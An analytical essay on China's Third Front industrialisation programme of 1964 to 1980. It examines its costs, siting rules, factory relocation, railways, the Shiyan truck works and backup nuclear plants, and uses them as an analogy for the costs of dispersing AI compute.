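# China's Third Front and the cost of dispersing AI compute

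## What the Third Front was and why it bears on AI compute

The Third Front (*sanxian*) was China's programme to build a second industrial base in its remote interior, so that the country could keep producing steel, power and weapons after an American or Soviet attack. Mao Zedong, chairman of the Communist Party, proposed it in May 1964, and by 1980 the government had launched more than 1,100 large and medium-sized projects in thirteen provinces and regions. Few people outside the programme knew of it at the time. According to the historian Meyskens in *Mao's Third Front*, the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, first used the phrase "Third Front construction" in January 1978.

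Official Chinese histories now tend to present the programme as the first of several campaigns to develop the poor interior. Batson rejects that reading in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, because the motive was fear of an imminent attack. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017), an economic study of the programme's effects on local economies, also starts from the fact that the government put large plants in an under-developed hinterland for national defence. Judging whether the Third Front was worth its cost therefore requires counting protection as well as output.

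### Three fronts and fourteen cities

Mao's scheme divided China by exposure to attack. The First Front was the coast and the exposed north-west, the Second Front was the belt behind the coast, and the Third Front was the deep interior. At first Mao mainly meant the south-west, but in September 1964 the planners announced a wider area. According to *波澜壮阔建三线 重庆工业挺“脊梁”* (佘, 2024), a feature in the newspaper *Chongqing Daily*, this area was the south-west and north-west plus the western parts of Hunan, Hubei and Henan. "Third Front" came to mean both the region and the programme to industrialise it.

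The programme had two tiers. Central ministries planned and ran the Big Third Front, the main base in the south-west and north-west. Provinces on the First and Second Fronts built the Small Third Front in their own mountains, and *Afterlives of the Third Front* describes its plants as backup military-industrial facilities. These plants were individually small but numerous. Bachman's *Defence Industrialization in Guangdong* counts 229 Small Third Front enterprises among the 460 in China's ordnance industry in the 1980s. The two tiers were not divided exactly by region. Guangdong, a coastal province, had ten Small Third Front enterprises, which made such things as rifles, hand grenades and land mines, but it also had four ordnance plants that belonged to the Big Third Front.

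A short military report prompted the scheme. On 25 April 1964 the War Department of the General Staff (1964) reported to its deputy chief on how the economy would fare in a surprise attack. It found that fourteen cities of more than a million people together held about 60 per cent of the civil machinery industry, 50 per cent of the chemical industry and 52 per cent of the defence industry. Within the defence industry, they had 77.8 per cent of warship building, 72.7 per cent of aircraft production and 59 per cent of radio production, but only 44 per cent of weapons production. Meyskens summarises this as most Chinese industry being in fourteen big coastal cities, but the department gave shares only for particular branches and placed most of the cities, not all, on the coast.

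The department also worried that the main railway junctions, bridges and harbours lay near the same cities as the factories, so an attack on a city could cut transport as well. Of 232 large reservoirs, 52 lay near major transport lines and 17 near important cities, and none could release its water quickly in an emergency. Nobody had an effective plan for evacuating the population or keeping production going under bombardment, let alone for dealing with nuclear fallout. Yet the department proposed only a special committee to study "practical and feasible measures" that the economy could afford. The idea of building a whole new industrial base came from Mao.

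### From a consumer-goods plan to a war plan

In 1963 and early 1964 the leadership was drafting the Third Five-Year Plan, due to begin in 1966, with priorities quite different from those of the Third Front. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a forced industrialisation drive that began in 1958, had ended in a famine that killed around 30 million people. Deng Xiaoping, Liu Shaoqi and the chief planner Li Fuchun had since helped the economy recover by cutting investment and reopening rural markets. Their draft plan favoured agriculture, consumer goods and the coast. According to one Chinese account cited in Naughton's *The Third Front*, coastal areas were to receive 70 per cent of investment, the interior 20 per cent and areas in between 10 per cent.

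Mao objected at a meeting on 27 May 1964. The United States had bases from South Korea to the Philippines and was stepping up its aid to South Vietnam. The Soviet Union, a former ally, had some 200,000 troops on the northern border. Both had thousands of nuclear weapons, and China had not yet tested one. Mao argued that a country in that position needed a rear area to fall back on. Meyskens explains in *The Third Front Campaign* that Mao had in mind the 1930s, when Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government retreated inland after Japan invaded and found very little industry there. Naughton notes that Sichuan, the province at the centre of the wartime refuge, had held less than 1 per cent of the nation's industrial capital in 1936. Mao wanted to build the refuge before another war came. On 8 June he told the Politburo, the party's top body, that every province should also have its own military-industrial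 base.

With the famine only a few years behind them, his colleagues hesitated. They suggested surveys and plans for a few selected projects, and kept pressing for the coastal, consumer-oriented draft. The Gulf of Tonkin incident changed their minds. In early August, after reported clashes with North Vietnamese boats, the United States bombed North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in the region. The Chinese leaders now thought a war with the United States might be close. On 12 August the premier, Zhou Enlai, approved the core of the south-western base: a steelworks at Panzhihua in Sichuan, coal mines at Liupanshui in Guizhou, and three railways linking Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan.

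A week later, Li, Bo and Luo (1964) set out the general rules in *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself*. They wrote for both the planners and the army. Li Fuchun ran the State Planning Commission, Bo Yibo was a vice-premier and Luo Ruiqing was chief of the general staff. The three proposed to stop placing new projects on the First Front, to shrink or wind up most of those under way there, and to move factories, universities and research institutes inland.

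Historians disagree about how willingly China's leaders supported the Third Front. Naughton, writing in 1988, describes broad support among them. Meyskens argues that Mao used international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance, and cites meeting records published since 1988 in which they disagreed about the need for a Third Front and about its size. His evidence is stronger for the months before August. After that the two accounts are easier to reconcile, since Meyskens also finds that the leaders firmly supported the programme once the United States was bombing Vietnam. Mao still resented the delay, and in December he accused Liu, Deng and Li of sidelining him. In January 1965 he handed the Five-Year Plan to a new committee that excluded them. The programme was bound up from the start with both fear of attack and a struggle over who would direct the economy.

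Building then came in two waves. The first, from 1964 to 1966, went mostly to the south-west, where the steelworks, the mines and the railways were joined by a complex of conventional-weapons plants in the mountains around the city of Chongqing. In late 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, threw the work into disorder. The drop is visible even in national totals: in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Capital Construction and Innovation*, yearly spending on capital construction falls from 20.9 billion yuan in 1966 to 11.3 billion in 1968. ("Capital construction" was the planners' term for building new or larger plants, railways, power stations and other fixed works.)

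The second wave followed clashes between Chinese and Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Work resumed in the south-west, and the leadership ordered hundreds of new projects in central and north-western China. By 1971 national capital construction reached 34.1 billion yuan, three times the 1968 level. After President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, the prospect of war with the United States faded and the push to industrialise the interior lost its urgency.

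### What it cost, and when it ended

Published figures for the Third Front's total cost differ by a factor of ten. Meyskens gives 20.5 billion yuan in *Mao's Third Front*, while 佘 gives 205.2 billion, or about 40 per cent of all national capital construction in the period. That share is consistent with the official yearly series, in which national capital construction from 1965 to 1980 adds up to 526.2 billion yuan.

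| Check against the official series | If the cost was 20.5 billion yuan | If it was 205.2 billion yuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of national capital construction, 1965–1980 (526.2 billion) | 3.9% | 39.0% |
| Compared with capital construction in 1958–1960 (100.7 billion) | about a fifth | about double |

Only the larger figure, 205.2 billion yuan, gives the share of roughly two fifths that nearly everyone reports, including Meyskens himself in *The Third Front Campaign*. It is also the only one that fits his claim that the Third Front cost more than the First Five-Year Plan (1953 to 1957) and the Great Leap combined. Spending in 1958, the first year of the Leap, was 26.9 billion yuan, which already exceeds the smaller figure of 20.5 billion. Subtracting the Leap's three peak years from 205.2 billion leaves more than 100 billion to cover the five years of the Plan, and spending was 9.0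 and 14.3 billion in the two of those years that the series lists.

The figure of 20.5 billion probably comes from a mistake in converting units. Chinese statistics report money in *yi*, or hundreds of millions, so 2,052 *yi* is 205.2 billion, and misplacing the decimal point by one place gives 20.5 billion. The correct figure is therefore about 205 billion yuan, and the share is 39 per cent, counting from 1965. Including 1964 in the denominator would make it 38 per cent.

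The interior had always received some investment, so not all of the 39 per cent would otherwise have gone to the coast. Batson reports that the targeted provinces received 30 per cent or less of national investment before and after the campaign and around 50 per cent during it. His figures cover all investment in those provinces, so they are not exactly comparable with the 39 per cent. But they suggest that the Third Front redirected roughly a fifth of national investment at its height.

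Meyskens estimates that about 15 million people took part in the Third Front, roughly one million from towns and the rest from the countryside, and that around a million family members came too. About a quarter of the money went into factories that made war materiel. Much of the rest went into the mines, steelworks, power stations and railways that such factories need. Nearly 400 existing state enterprises moved inland from coastal cities, which means most of the Third Front was newly built rather than relocated.

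The end date is less settled than the cost. Naughton dates the programme from 1964 to 1971, while Batson ends it in about 1973, and Meyskens and most Chinese accounts end it in 1980. Naughton counts only the years when the Third Front made up all of the central government's industrial policy except oil, and stops when the government stopped planning great new projects. Bachman reports that the fall of the defence minister Lin Biao in 1971 and the thaw with Washington seem to have ended some extremely grandiose plans for the defence industry over the next five years. The 1980 date also covers later spending on unfinished Third Front projects, which according to Meyskens still took about a third of the national construction budget until the late 1970s.

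By a rough calculation, the Third Front spent about 125 billion yuan, some 60 per cent of its whole cost, after Naughton's end date. This assumes that it received a third of national capital construction from 1972 to 1980, which came to 376.5 billion yuan. The remaining 80 billion would be about 53 per cent of national capital construction in 1965 to 1971, close to the share that Batson reports for the campaign years. "About a third" and "the late 1970s" are loose terms, so the split could be well off. Even so, the programme probably spent more on finishing its projects than it had in the rushed years when they were begun.

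### Four ways to protect an industry

The August 1964 report mixed several measures that protect in different ways. Li and colleagues told ministries to move old factories out of the big cities whole, or to split them in two and send one part inland. They also required every new project, on any front, to follow a siting rule of "dispersion, closeness to mountains, and concealment".

Dispersal means spreading an activity across many sites so that no single attack destroys much of it. Nine of the larger ordnance plants around Chongqing were scattered deep in the mountains, and 佘 reports that the government later moved them all to a single town.

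Relocation means moving existing plants, machines or staff to a new place, whether or not they are scattered there. Naughton mentions the Hanjiang Machine Tool Factory, which moved from Shanghai to the mountains outside Hanzhong in southern Shaanxi. The move put the factory farther from American bombers, but it was still one factory, and a bomber that found it could have destroyed all of it.

Duplication means building a second copy of a facility so that its function survives the loss of the first. Bachman's list for Guangdong includes two factories that made 7.62 mm ammunition. The Lingnan Tool Factory started on the mainland in 1965, and the Guanghua Machinery Factory started a year later on the island of Hainan. If an attack had destroyed either, the province would still have had the other. Splitting one factory in two, by contrast, may make production easier to stop. If one half makes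 parts that the other half needs, an attacker can stop both by hitting either.

Hardening means making a single site harder to destroy. The best-known example is the 816 nuclear works at Fuling, near Chongqing, which its builders put underground.

Planners could combine relocation, duplication, hardening and dispersal, and often did, but their costs differ. Most of the cost of relocation comes once, from the move and the production lost during it. Duplication requires a second set of machines, and hardening makes a site more expensive to build. Dispersal adds costs for as long as the plants run, because parts, people and instructions have to travel between sites every working day.

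### The same problem with AI compute

AI compute is the stock of specialised chips, with their power supply and networks, that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Much of it sits in a few very large data centres, because chips working on the same training run have to exchange results constantly, and they do this fastest when they are close together. This puts a developer or a country in something like the position the War Department described in 1964, since a rival that wanted to slow its AI research might sabotage a handful of buildings or the power lines that feed them. Spreading the chips over many sites would make this harder, as proposals to disperse AI compute point out, but it would also slow the research by an amount that is hard to predict. The Third Front shows what happened when a country dispersed its industry on a large scale, but its losses can't be applied directly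 to AI compute. Chinese factories were delayed by waiting for ore and spare parts to arrive on mountain roads, whereas dispersed chips would wait for data sent over optical fibre. A good part of the Third Front's losses may also have come from haste, remoteness and politics rather than from dispersal.

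## Choosing sites, moving factories and building in a hurry

Before a Third Front factory could make anything, planners had to find a valley for it and transfer workers and machines from a plant on the coast. Builders then put it up, often before engineers had finished the plans. Each of these choices made sense to people who expected an attack within a few years, but each also had drawbacks.

### Finding a valley

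Li and colleagues had asked in August 1964 for dispersion, closeness to mountains and concealment. *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens, 2015) reports that project administrators were ordered to conceal industry near mountains and inside caves. Steep slopes made a plant hard to spot and to attack from the air, and a cave roof protected the machines even if the enemy knew where they were.

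Meyskens argues that the leaders expected to fight a much stronger opponent and wanted strongholds that it could not easily reach. He also notes that the map of the Third Front closely resembles maps of the Communists' guerrilla bases of the 1920s to 1940s and of the Long March, their retreat across China in 1934 and 1935. He takes this as a sign that the leaders were preparing to fight the last war again. But the maps would look alike even if nobody in 1964 had been thinking about the Long March, because guerrillas and factory planners both wanted places that a better-armed enemy would struggle to reach, and in China that means inland mountains.

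The rule was expensive to follow. A factory in an empty valley needs its own streets, water mains and power lines, which a city would already have. If a ministry divides one factory among several valleys, it has to pay for several sets, as well as for lorries to carry half-finished parts between valleys. Narrow valleys also have little flat ground, so workshops go where they fit rather than in the order of production. Caves cost even more, because builders had to dig out and reinforce them and provide air, light and drainage before installing any machines.

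Naughton writes in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that most projects of the Big Third Front went to remote mountain sites, and some went underground or into caves. But he also mentions two factories at Luzhou in Sichuan that stood on the exposed edge of a city, where one would expect to find factories.

The need for railways conflicted with the siting rule. A steelworks needs trainloads of ore and coal, and the south-west could supply both, but the region needed many other goods from the rest of the country. The finance minister, Li Xiannian, made this point about the Hunan–Guizhou railway, one of the new lines. But a railway is easy to see from the air, and an attacker can follow it to whatever is built beside it.

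The compromise was often to run the main line some distance from a large plant. According to Meyskens, the trunk railways bypassed the steelworks at Panzhihua and Shuicheng and the automobile works at Shiyan, so each plant needed extra roads and branch lines. Meyskens calls this clearly inefficient and reads it as evidence of how much the leadership was willing to spend to keep its wartime industry safe.

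The need for concealment also affected construction in Beijing. In the city's archive, Meyskens found plans for an underground passage connecting the government's headquarters to the first subway line. Engineers extended the subway into the mountains west of the city, to the start of a new north–south railway, so that political and military leaders could escape in wartime.

### Moving plants off the coast

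Planners wanted to move factories before a war because they doubted they could move them during one. In 1964 western China had only 19 per cent of the country's railway track. Meyskens thinks that if war had forced the government out of the eastern industrial cities, it would probably have had to leave much of its machinery behind because too few railway lines ran west.

Chinese histories of the programme commonly count about 380 relocated projects between 1964 and 1970, with 145,000 workers and 38,000 pieces of equipment. Meyskens also gives 380, and notes that this is more than the Nationalists moved inland during the Second World War. That is an average of about 380 workers and 100 pieces of equipment per project. A few moves may have been much larger, but most must have involved a small factory or part of a bigger one. The 145,000 workers were about a seventh of the roughly one million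 townspeople who Meyskens estimates took part in the Third Front.

A ministry could move a factory whole or split it, as Li and colleagues had proposed. Moving it whole kept an experienced workforce together, but production stopped when the workers unbolted the first machines and did not resume until the new site had power. Splitting it let the coastal half keep working but left both halves short of skilled people, and if the old factory had only one of a particular machine, only one half could have it.

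Naughton reports that Shanghai factories moved to southern Anhui, the province to the west, or set up duplicate plants there, and that they employed at least 100,000 people in Anhui. This was part of the Small Third Front, and the distances were modest compared with a move to Sichuan.

In Shandong, on the coast between Beijing and Shanghai, size seems to have influenced how far a factory moved. Sixteen general machinery factories moved from coastal cities to the mountains in the province's interior, while six larger ones left Shandong for the Big Third Front.

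Coastal plants were supposed to send their best people and machines. This made practical sense because an isolated factory in a valley could not borrow a toolmaker or a spare part from a nearby plant, and its own staff had to solve its problems. Naughton adds that many workers and managers volunteered, in a political climate that made volunteering look heroic, and that the new plants attracted capable, dedicated workers. He concludes that counting the people and pricing the machinery understates what the Third Front cost.

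That conclusion follows if the best workers would have produced more if they had stayed. The lost output is hard to measure because, in a headcount, a toolmaker who moves from Shanghai to Guizhou counts as one worker in either place, and so does the less experienced person who takes over the old job.

### Building before the design was finished

During the second wave of construction, from 1969 to 1972, the government told projects to survey the ground, draw up plans and build at the same time, a policy it called the Three Simultaneities (*san bian*). Normally engineers base their plans on a completed survey and start building only when the plans are ready.

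Meyskens uses provincial and project records to describe what tended to happen when the policy reached a railway site. An order arrived to finish a structure by a certain date. The technical staff said they needed longer, usually because machines and materials had not arrived. The managers, most of whom were by then military representatives, accused them of "slavish comprador philosophy" (a comprador was a Chinese agent of a foreign firm), meaning that they trusted machinery more than the masses. The managers then set a deadline even earlier than the original one.

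An engineer who had seen this happen had good reason to keep quiet the next time. The policy skipped a step in the procedure, and it therefore also discouraged the people most likely to notice a mistake from reporting it.

Crews built structures before surveyors knew whether the ground would hold them, and sometimes before a design existed. Many railway lines then needed years of repairs. The Xiangfan–Chongqing railway opened to traffic in 1973, but Meyskens considers it not really ready for use until 1979. Two other long lines, Beijing–Liuzhou and Hunan–Guizhou, had the same problem.

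There is a serious argument that if war is a year off, a bad railway next spring is more useful than a good one in five years. Meyskens points out that China had made effective use of poor-quality railways in the Korean War. But the argument depends on the bad railway working when it is needed, and a line that opens on time but then spends six years under repair may not.

Trucks and cement were scarce, so managers reserved them for long tunnels and big bridges. Elsewhere, some crews replaced cement with dirt and straw, or iron and steel with timber. Men cut into hillsides with hand tools, hauled heavy machinery on foot and flattened roads by pushing stone cylinders over them. Nearby counties and communes set up "Support the Front" offices, which told local groups to donate wood, food and daily necessities. These donations were also a cost of the Third Front, even if no construction budget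 recorded them.

Workers were the main substitute for machinery. Meyskens estimates that around 5.5 million people worked on the railways, more than 80 per cent of them from rural militias, which were units of villagers, nearly all men, under military organisation. The rest came from the army's Railway Corps and from regional railway offices, which supplied most of the trained builders. Many militiamen seem to have set out with some enthusiasm, but it often faded because they had to walk for days to reach sites hundreds of kilometres from home, and some collapsed from exhaustion.

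The figures Meyskens collected for individual lines show how much the second wave relied on this labour. The last two columns below are calculated from his totals.

| Railway and years of Third Front work | Length (km) | Bridges and tunnels, share of line | People who took part | Militia share | People per km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guiyang–Kunming, 1964–1966 | 639 | 16% | 300,000 | 63% | 470 |
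| Chengdu–Kunming, 1964–1970 | 1,100 | 40% | 734,000 | 46% | 670 |
| Xiangfan–Chongqing, 1968–1979 | 916 | 44% | 1,301,000 | 75% | 1,420 |
| Hunan–Guizhou, 1969–1972 | 902 | 19% | 1,135,000 | 88% | 1,260 |
| Jiaozuo–Zhicheng, 1970–1971 | 753 | 7% | 1,186,000 | 97% | 1,570 |

The rail lines begun in the late 1960s or later used roughly two to three times as many people per kilometre as the earlier ones. The obvious explanation is the deadline. The Jiaozuo–Zhicheng line, whose builders had only two years, had the largest workforce per kilometre even though it had by far the smallest share of bridges and tunnels, so terrain doesn't explain the difference.

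These counts include everyone who took part, however briefly, so a line that employed a million people for a year may have used no more labour in total than one that employed half a million for two. But the figures do show that the hurried lines relied far more on farmers with shovels and far less on trained crews, which must have caused more mistakes.

### The Chengdu–Kunming railway

The railway from Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan, to Kunming, the capital of Yunnan, was one of the three lines that Zhou Enlai approved in August 1964. According to Meyskens, the south-west then had no railways between its provinces. The plan for the new base depended on them, because the steelworks was at Panzhihua, in the far south of Sichuan, and the coal was in Guizhou.

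Builders had started on the route in 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, but made little progress before the famine. When work resumed in 1964, the line became one of the largest engineering projects in the country. It ran for 1,100 kilometres and needed 991 bridges and 427 tunnels, an average of one bridge or tunnel every 800 metres. About 360,000 members of the Railway Corps worked on it, along with 341,000 militiamen and 34,000 people from the railway offices. They finished it in 1970.

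Naughton puts the number of workers killed at 2,100, nearly two for every kilometre. He blames "campaign-style" construction, and notes that many more people died building this line than building the first US transcontinental railway in the 1860s. Workers had to rebuild many parts of the line because of design errors. Even then, he writes, it rarely carried passengers during the 1980s and 1990s.

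The builders of the modern line between the two cities abandoned about a quarter of the original route and took an entirely new course in many sections. The line no longer goes through Panzhihua, although reaching Panzhihua was one of the main reasons for building the first one. Naughton therefore doubts how much the Third Front contributed to this part of China's railway network.

Meyskens is more favourable to the railways, though he writes about all of them together. The Third Front added more than 8,000 kilometres of track in western China, 55 per cent of all the track China built between 1965 and 1980. This cut some journeys in the region from days to hours. By 1980 annual rail freight in western China had quadrupled, to about a third of the national total. Mines along the three south-western lines had made the south-west self-sufficient in coal and iron products and were sending coal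 to three provinces farther east and south.

Both accounts can be true, because a railway can be useless to passengers and still carry a lot of coal. But Meyskens's totals cover several lines, so they can't show how much the Chengdu–Kunming railway contributed by itself. The quarter of the route that Naughton describes as abandoned is also weaker evidence of waste than it seems. Three quarters is a lot of a 1960s route to keep, given that engineers can now dig long tunnels that their predecessors had to avoid. The deaths and the rebuilding are harder to excuse, since a slower schedule would probably have prevented some of both.

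Most of the remaining cost came from building somewhere remote. A steelworks at Panzhihua needed a railway through the mountains whether its workshops stood in one valley or in ten. In that sense the railway, the biggest single expense of the south-western base, had little to do with dispersal.

### The truck works at Shiyan

The Second Automobile Works shows how these choices affected one factory. China already had the First Auto Works at Changchun in the north-east. The government had founded it in 1953 with Soviet technology, and it had produced its first truck in 1956. The South China Morning Post's *40 years of reform and opening up* says that choosing a site for a second works took a decade. Planners must therefore have begun looking well before the Third Front existed, and it determined only the location of a truck works that China was going to build anyway.

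Planners first chose Wuhan, an industrial city on the Yangtze, for the plant, according to Time's *False Alarm*. After the break with the Soviet Union they picked Shiyan, in the mountains of north-western Hubei. *Time* dates the decision to 1968, and other accounts to 1969. The Wudang mountains were supposed to shield the plant from attack. The area has about eighty deep valleys, and Wuhan, the nearest transport hub, was four hours away by train even after the railway arrived.

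According to Luo and Zhu's *Local Adjustment with Path-dependence* (2018), the central government put the Shiyan truck factory's 23 sub-factories in eight to ten valleys for air defence. They were spread over roughly 10 to 22 kilometres and joined by mountain roads, bridges and railway tracks. Parts had to travel through the mountains between sub-factories, whereas in an ordinary truck factory they would have moved across a yard.

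Planners put housing next to the factories, so Shiyan grew as eight separate clusters, each three to five kilometres from the next. Each cluster had its own schools, hospital, warehouses and freight yard. Later industries settled beside the existing clusters, so the town stayed scattered after the military reason for it had gone. Luo and Zhu say that the pattern made no economic sense and that the town developed smoothly only because the central government kept paying for it.

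The staff came largely from Changchun. Naughton writes that the very best workers there competed to go, both out of idealism and because they thought the new works was the industry's future and a place to make a career. Some of China's most sophisticated machinery went with them. His source is a 2018 interview with a former manager of the works, who may have remembered his colleagues kindly. But later careers suggest that the works attracted able people. Li Lanqing, who spent several years there, became executive vice-premier, and Chen Qingtai, who turned the works into one of China's first conglomerates, went on to help reform state enterprises.

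The Los Angeles Times interviewed the plant's executive vice-president, Ma Yue, for *Detroit of China Surrounded by Backwater of Poverty* (1990). Ma, who had come in 1971, remembered finding only rice paddies. There was no housing, so the staff lodged with farmers. Young men who came to work there later had trouble finding wives, so the authorities built a textile mill to attract young women.

To build the town and the factory together, the government had the head of the works also run the city and its party organisation until 1982. The head could assign workers to the factory or the city, encourage employees' families to work in local shops and workshops, and ask Beijing directly for money for schools, clinics and fire stations. Between 1973 and 1982 the Ministry of Finance gave Shiyan 47.1 million yuan for basic urban infrastructure. The arrangement made decisions quick, but the profits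 of the works went to the central government, so the city had little income.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the works made 135,000 trucks in 1989 and had already sold all of the 140,000 vehicles it would make in 1990. It was then China's largest truck manufacturer. The National Academies' *Structure and Capability of China's Automotive Industry* puts national output of motor vehicles in 1989 at almost 600,000, so the works made between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Naughton's statement that the works "actually produced very few trucks there" before it moved out of the mountains is therefore wrong for the 1980s. Some of its trucks may have come from plants outside Shiyan, but the company was still based in the city and ran its final assembly line there.

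Naughton's description fits the 1970s much better. China made just over 100,000 vehicles in 1971, when Ma and his colleagues were living with farmers, and fewer than 150,000 in 1978. Unless older factories were cutting back, Shiyan can't have been making more than about 50,000 trucks a year by 1978, nearly a decade after the planners chose the site. The true figure was probably well below that, because the number of vehicle factories rose to more than fifty during the 1970s and they all shared in the increase in output. The National Academies report that the Shiyan works did not reach its design capacity until 1986.

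It therefore took about seventeen years to get from choosing the site to full production. The National Academies say that mountain locations hindered production at Shiyan and at other truck plants of the period. The mountains were certainly a burden, but the works made its 135,000 trucks in the same valleys, with the same distances between workshops, so the layout alone can't explain why it had made so few ten years earlier. The hurried start, the Cultural Revolution and the state of the railway are also plausible causes. The main line through the area, the Xiangfan–Chongqing railway, was ready for use only in 1979, according to Meyskens.

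Even once the works was running well, its location cost it money every year. Ma told the Los Angeles Times that the works had to pay for its own schools and welfare because it was in the mountains. In 1989 it spent about a tenth of its 600 million yuan profit on welfare. This was about 750 yuan for each of its 80,000 employees, or roughly a quarter of a worker's annual earnings there. The total of about 60 million yuan was also more than the Ministry of Finance had given the city for infrastructure in a decade, although prices had risen a good deal by 1989.

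Ma's explanation is only partly right. Chinese state enterprises generally had to provide housing, schools and other facilities for their staff, as the National Academies point out, so a truck works in Wuhan would have paid for many of the same things. Shiyan cost more because the area had few existing services and because the works had to repeat these facilities in every cluster.

Isolation also made it difficult to bring in parts, so the works built up its own suppliers and by 1990 obtained 70 per cent of its parts locally. This gave Shiyan jobs when unemployment was a worry in much of China, but it probably also tied the works to suppliers it would not have chosen in Wuhan.

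To expand, the company chose sites outside the valleys. It planned to make cars with the French firm Citroën, at first 150,000 a year and later up to 300,000, and put the car plant in Wuhan, where finished cars could leave by the Yangtze. The engines, up to 400,000 a year, were to come from Xiangfan, on the plains about 190 kilometres east of Shiyan. Asked why the works was in Shiyan at all, Ma said, "It was the 1960s, and we had no choice." Company officials admitted that being nearly a thousand kilometres inland from Shanghai was a disadvantage as the car market opened up.

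Naughton writes that the entire enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan. But in 1990 the company still intended to keep Shiyan as its base. Luo and Zhu describe the works and its related industries as dominating Shiyan's production long after the reforms began. Much of the move to Wuhan was therefore new investment. Gathering 23 sub-factories from their valleys would have been expensive, so the company, which had become the Dongfeng Motor Corporation, put its next plant in Wuhan, the city planners had first wanted for the truck works.

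## Moving nuclear, electronics and research work inland

The Third Front also moved nuclear plants, electronics firms and research institutes into the interior. They depended on small groups of specialists whom the government could not quickly replace, so they are the best place to look for whether the move affected research.

### Copies of the nuclear plants

China's first nuclear plants were already far from the coast. A plant at Lanzhou, in north-western Gansu province, enriched uranium, and a complex at Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert, made plutonium, which is also used in atomic bombs. A plant at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, made reactor fuel. The government had started the industry with Soviet help in the late 1950s, when the expected enemy was the United States. After the break with Moscow, these plants were in the part of China that faced the Soviet Union.

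The nuclear ministry, then called the Second Ministry of Machine Building, began looking for safer sites in March 1964, two months before Mao proposed the Third Front, according to *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017), which reconstructs the programme from Chinese sources. According to *The history of fissile-material production in China* (Zhang, 2019), Heping in Sichuan backed up Lanzhou, a fuel plant at Yibin backed up Baotou, and two separate complexes, at Fuling and Guangyuan, backed up Jiuquan.

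For a long time, outsiders knew very little about this. The nuclear ministry wrote in the 1980s that it had begun a "rear base area" in 1966 and brought it into production around 1970, but it did not say where. Naughton quoted the statement in 1988 and guessed that the base was in western Hunan or south-western Hubei. Zhang's dates suggest that it was at Heping in Sichuan.

His dates also make it possible to compare two of the copies with their originals.

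| Plant | Building began | Began operating | Reached design capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant (original) | Spring 1958 | April 1963 | Mid-1975 |
| Heping enrichment plant (copy) | 1966 | June 1970 | About 1975 |
| Jiuquan reactor (original) | March 1960 | October 1966 | Mid-1975 |
| Guangyuan reactor (copy) | October 1969 | December 1973 | October 1974 |

Each copy of the Jiuquan reactor took a little over four years to build. The original took more than six and a half, but work stopped for nearly two of those years because the Soviet experts had left and the ministry was concentrating on Lanzhou. Without the stoppage, it would have taken under five years, so the copies were only slightly quicker to build.

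The larger difference came after start-up. The Jiuquan reactor took almost nine years to reach its design power. Guangyuan, the copy, took ten months, so it reached full power first despite starting up seven years later. Jiuquan had many accidents in its early years. In January 1969 a fuel channel overheated and the fuel melted, and workers spent more than twenty hours dealing with it under high radiation. Zhang attributes Guangyuan's quick progress partly to what its operators had learned at Jiuquan and partly to a simpler cooling system, which took water from a river and returned it downstream.

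Many of those operators had come from Jiuquan. In July 1969 Lin Biao reportedly proposed moving the Jiuquan reactor to Sichuan. The plant's scientists objected that the move would destroy it, and Zhou Enlai ordered them to leave it in place and raise its output. The government moved most of the staff instead. In November it divided Jiuquan's employees into three groups. The largest went to Guangyuan, another went to Fuling, and a small group stayed to keep the reactor running.

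The split did no obvious harm to the old reactor. After 1970 it ran without an unscheduled shutdown until its operators shut it down for repairs at the start of 1974. There is no way to tell whether it would have reached full power sooner with its whole staff.

The copies also produced material for weapons. Zhang estimates that Guangyuan made 1.4 of the roughly 3.4 tonnes of weapons plutonium that the two reactors could have produced. Heping had the capacity to make about 11 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by 1987, compared with about 6 tonnes at Lanzhou, which stopped making it around 1980. These estimates are based on capacity and operating time, but they leave little doubt that the rear plants worked.

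This is a much better record than most Third Front factories had. Comparing Jiuquan with Guangyuan shows that a second plant is easier to get running than the first, particularly when the people who ran the first one go to the second. It can't show the effect of remoteness, because Jiuquan's site in the Gobi Desert was at least as remote as Guangyuan's in Sichuan.

Guangyuan was also an incomplete backup until its plutonium extraction plant opened in 1976, ten years after the government first decided to build a full replacement for Jiuquan. A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, and a separate plant has to extract it chemically. If an attack had destroyed Jiuquan before 1976, the Guangyuan reactor could have kept making plutonium, but China would have had no large plant to extract it.

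### The plant inside the mountain

Project 816, the underground works at Fuling, was the government's first attempt to copy Jiuquan. The government approved it in 1966, and work began in February 1967. The reactor and its extraction plant were to stand in caves beneath a mountain, in an area where thick fog often hid the ground from satellites. The caves were reportedly designed to withstand a one-megaton hydrogen bomb exploding overhead.

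The rock turned out to be extremely hard, and digging was slow. By 1968, after Soviet troops had occupied Czechoslovakia, the leadership no longer thought it could wait for this hardened backup. It ordered a second copy of Jiuquan, to be built quickly and above ground at Guangyuan.

Work at Fuling nevertheless continued for another fourteen years. The government suspended the project in June 1982 and ended it in June 1984, when builders had finished about 85 per cent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 per cent of the equipment. Nobody loaded fuel into the reactor. The caves cover 104,000 square metres, and the main hall is about 70 metres high. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists worked on the project, and at least 70 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The plant was still so obscure when it opened to tourists that *Project 816* (2010), from the International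 Panel on Fissile Materials, treated it as a discovery.

Published costs for Project 816 differ by a factor of more than 100. Zhang gives 740 million yuan, while the South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* gives 80 billion. The Post's figure can't be right, since it would be 39 per cent of everything China spent on the Third Front. Zhang's would be less than half of one per cent, which is plausible for one very large plant. It is still more than the 638 million yuan that Naughton gives for the Liujiaxia dam in Gansu, which produced electricity. There seems to be no published cost for Jiuquan or Guangyuan, so we can compare the copies with the originals only by how long they took.

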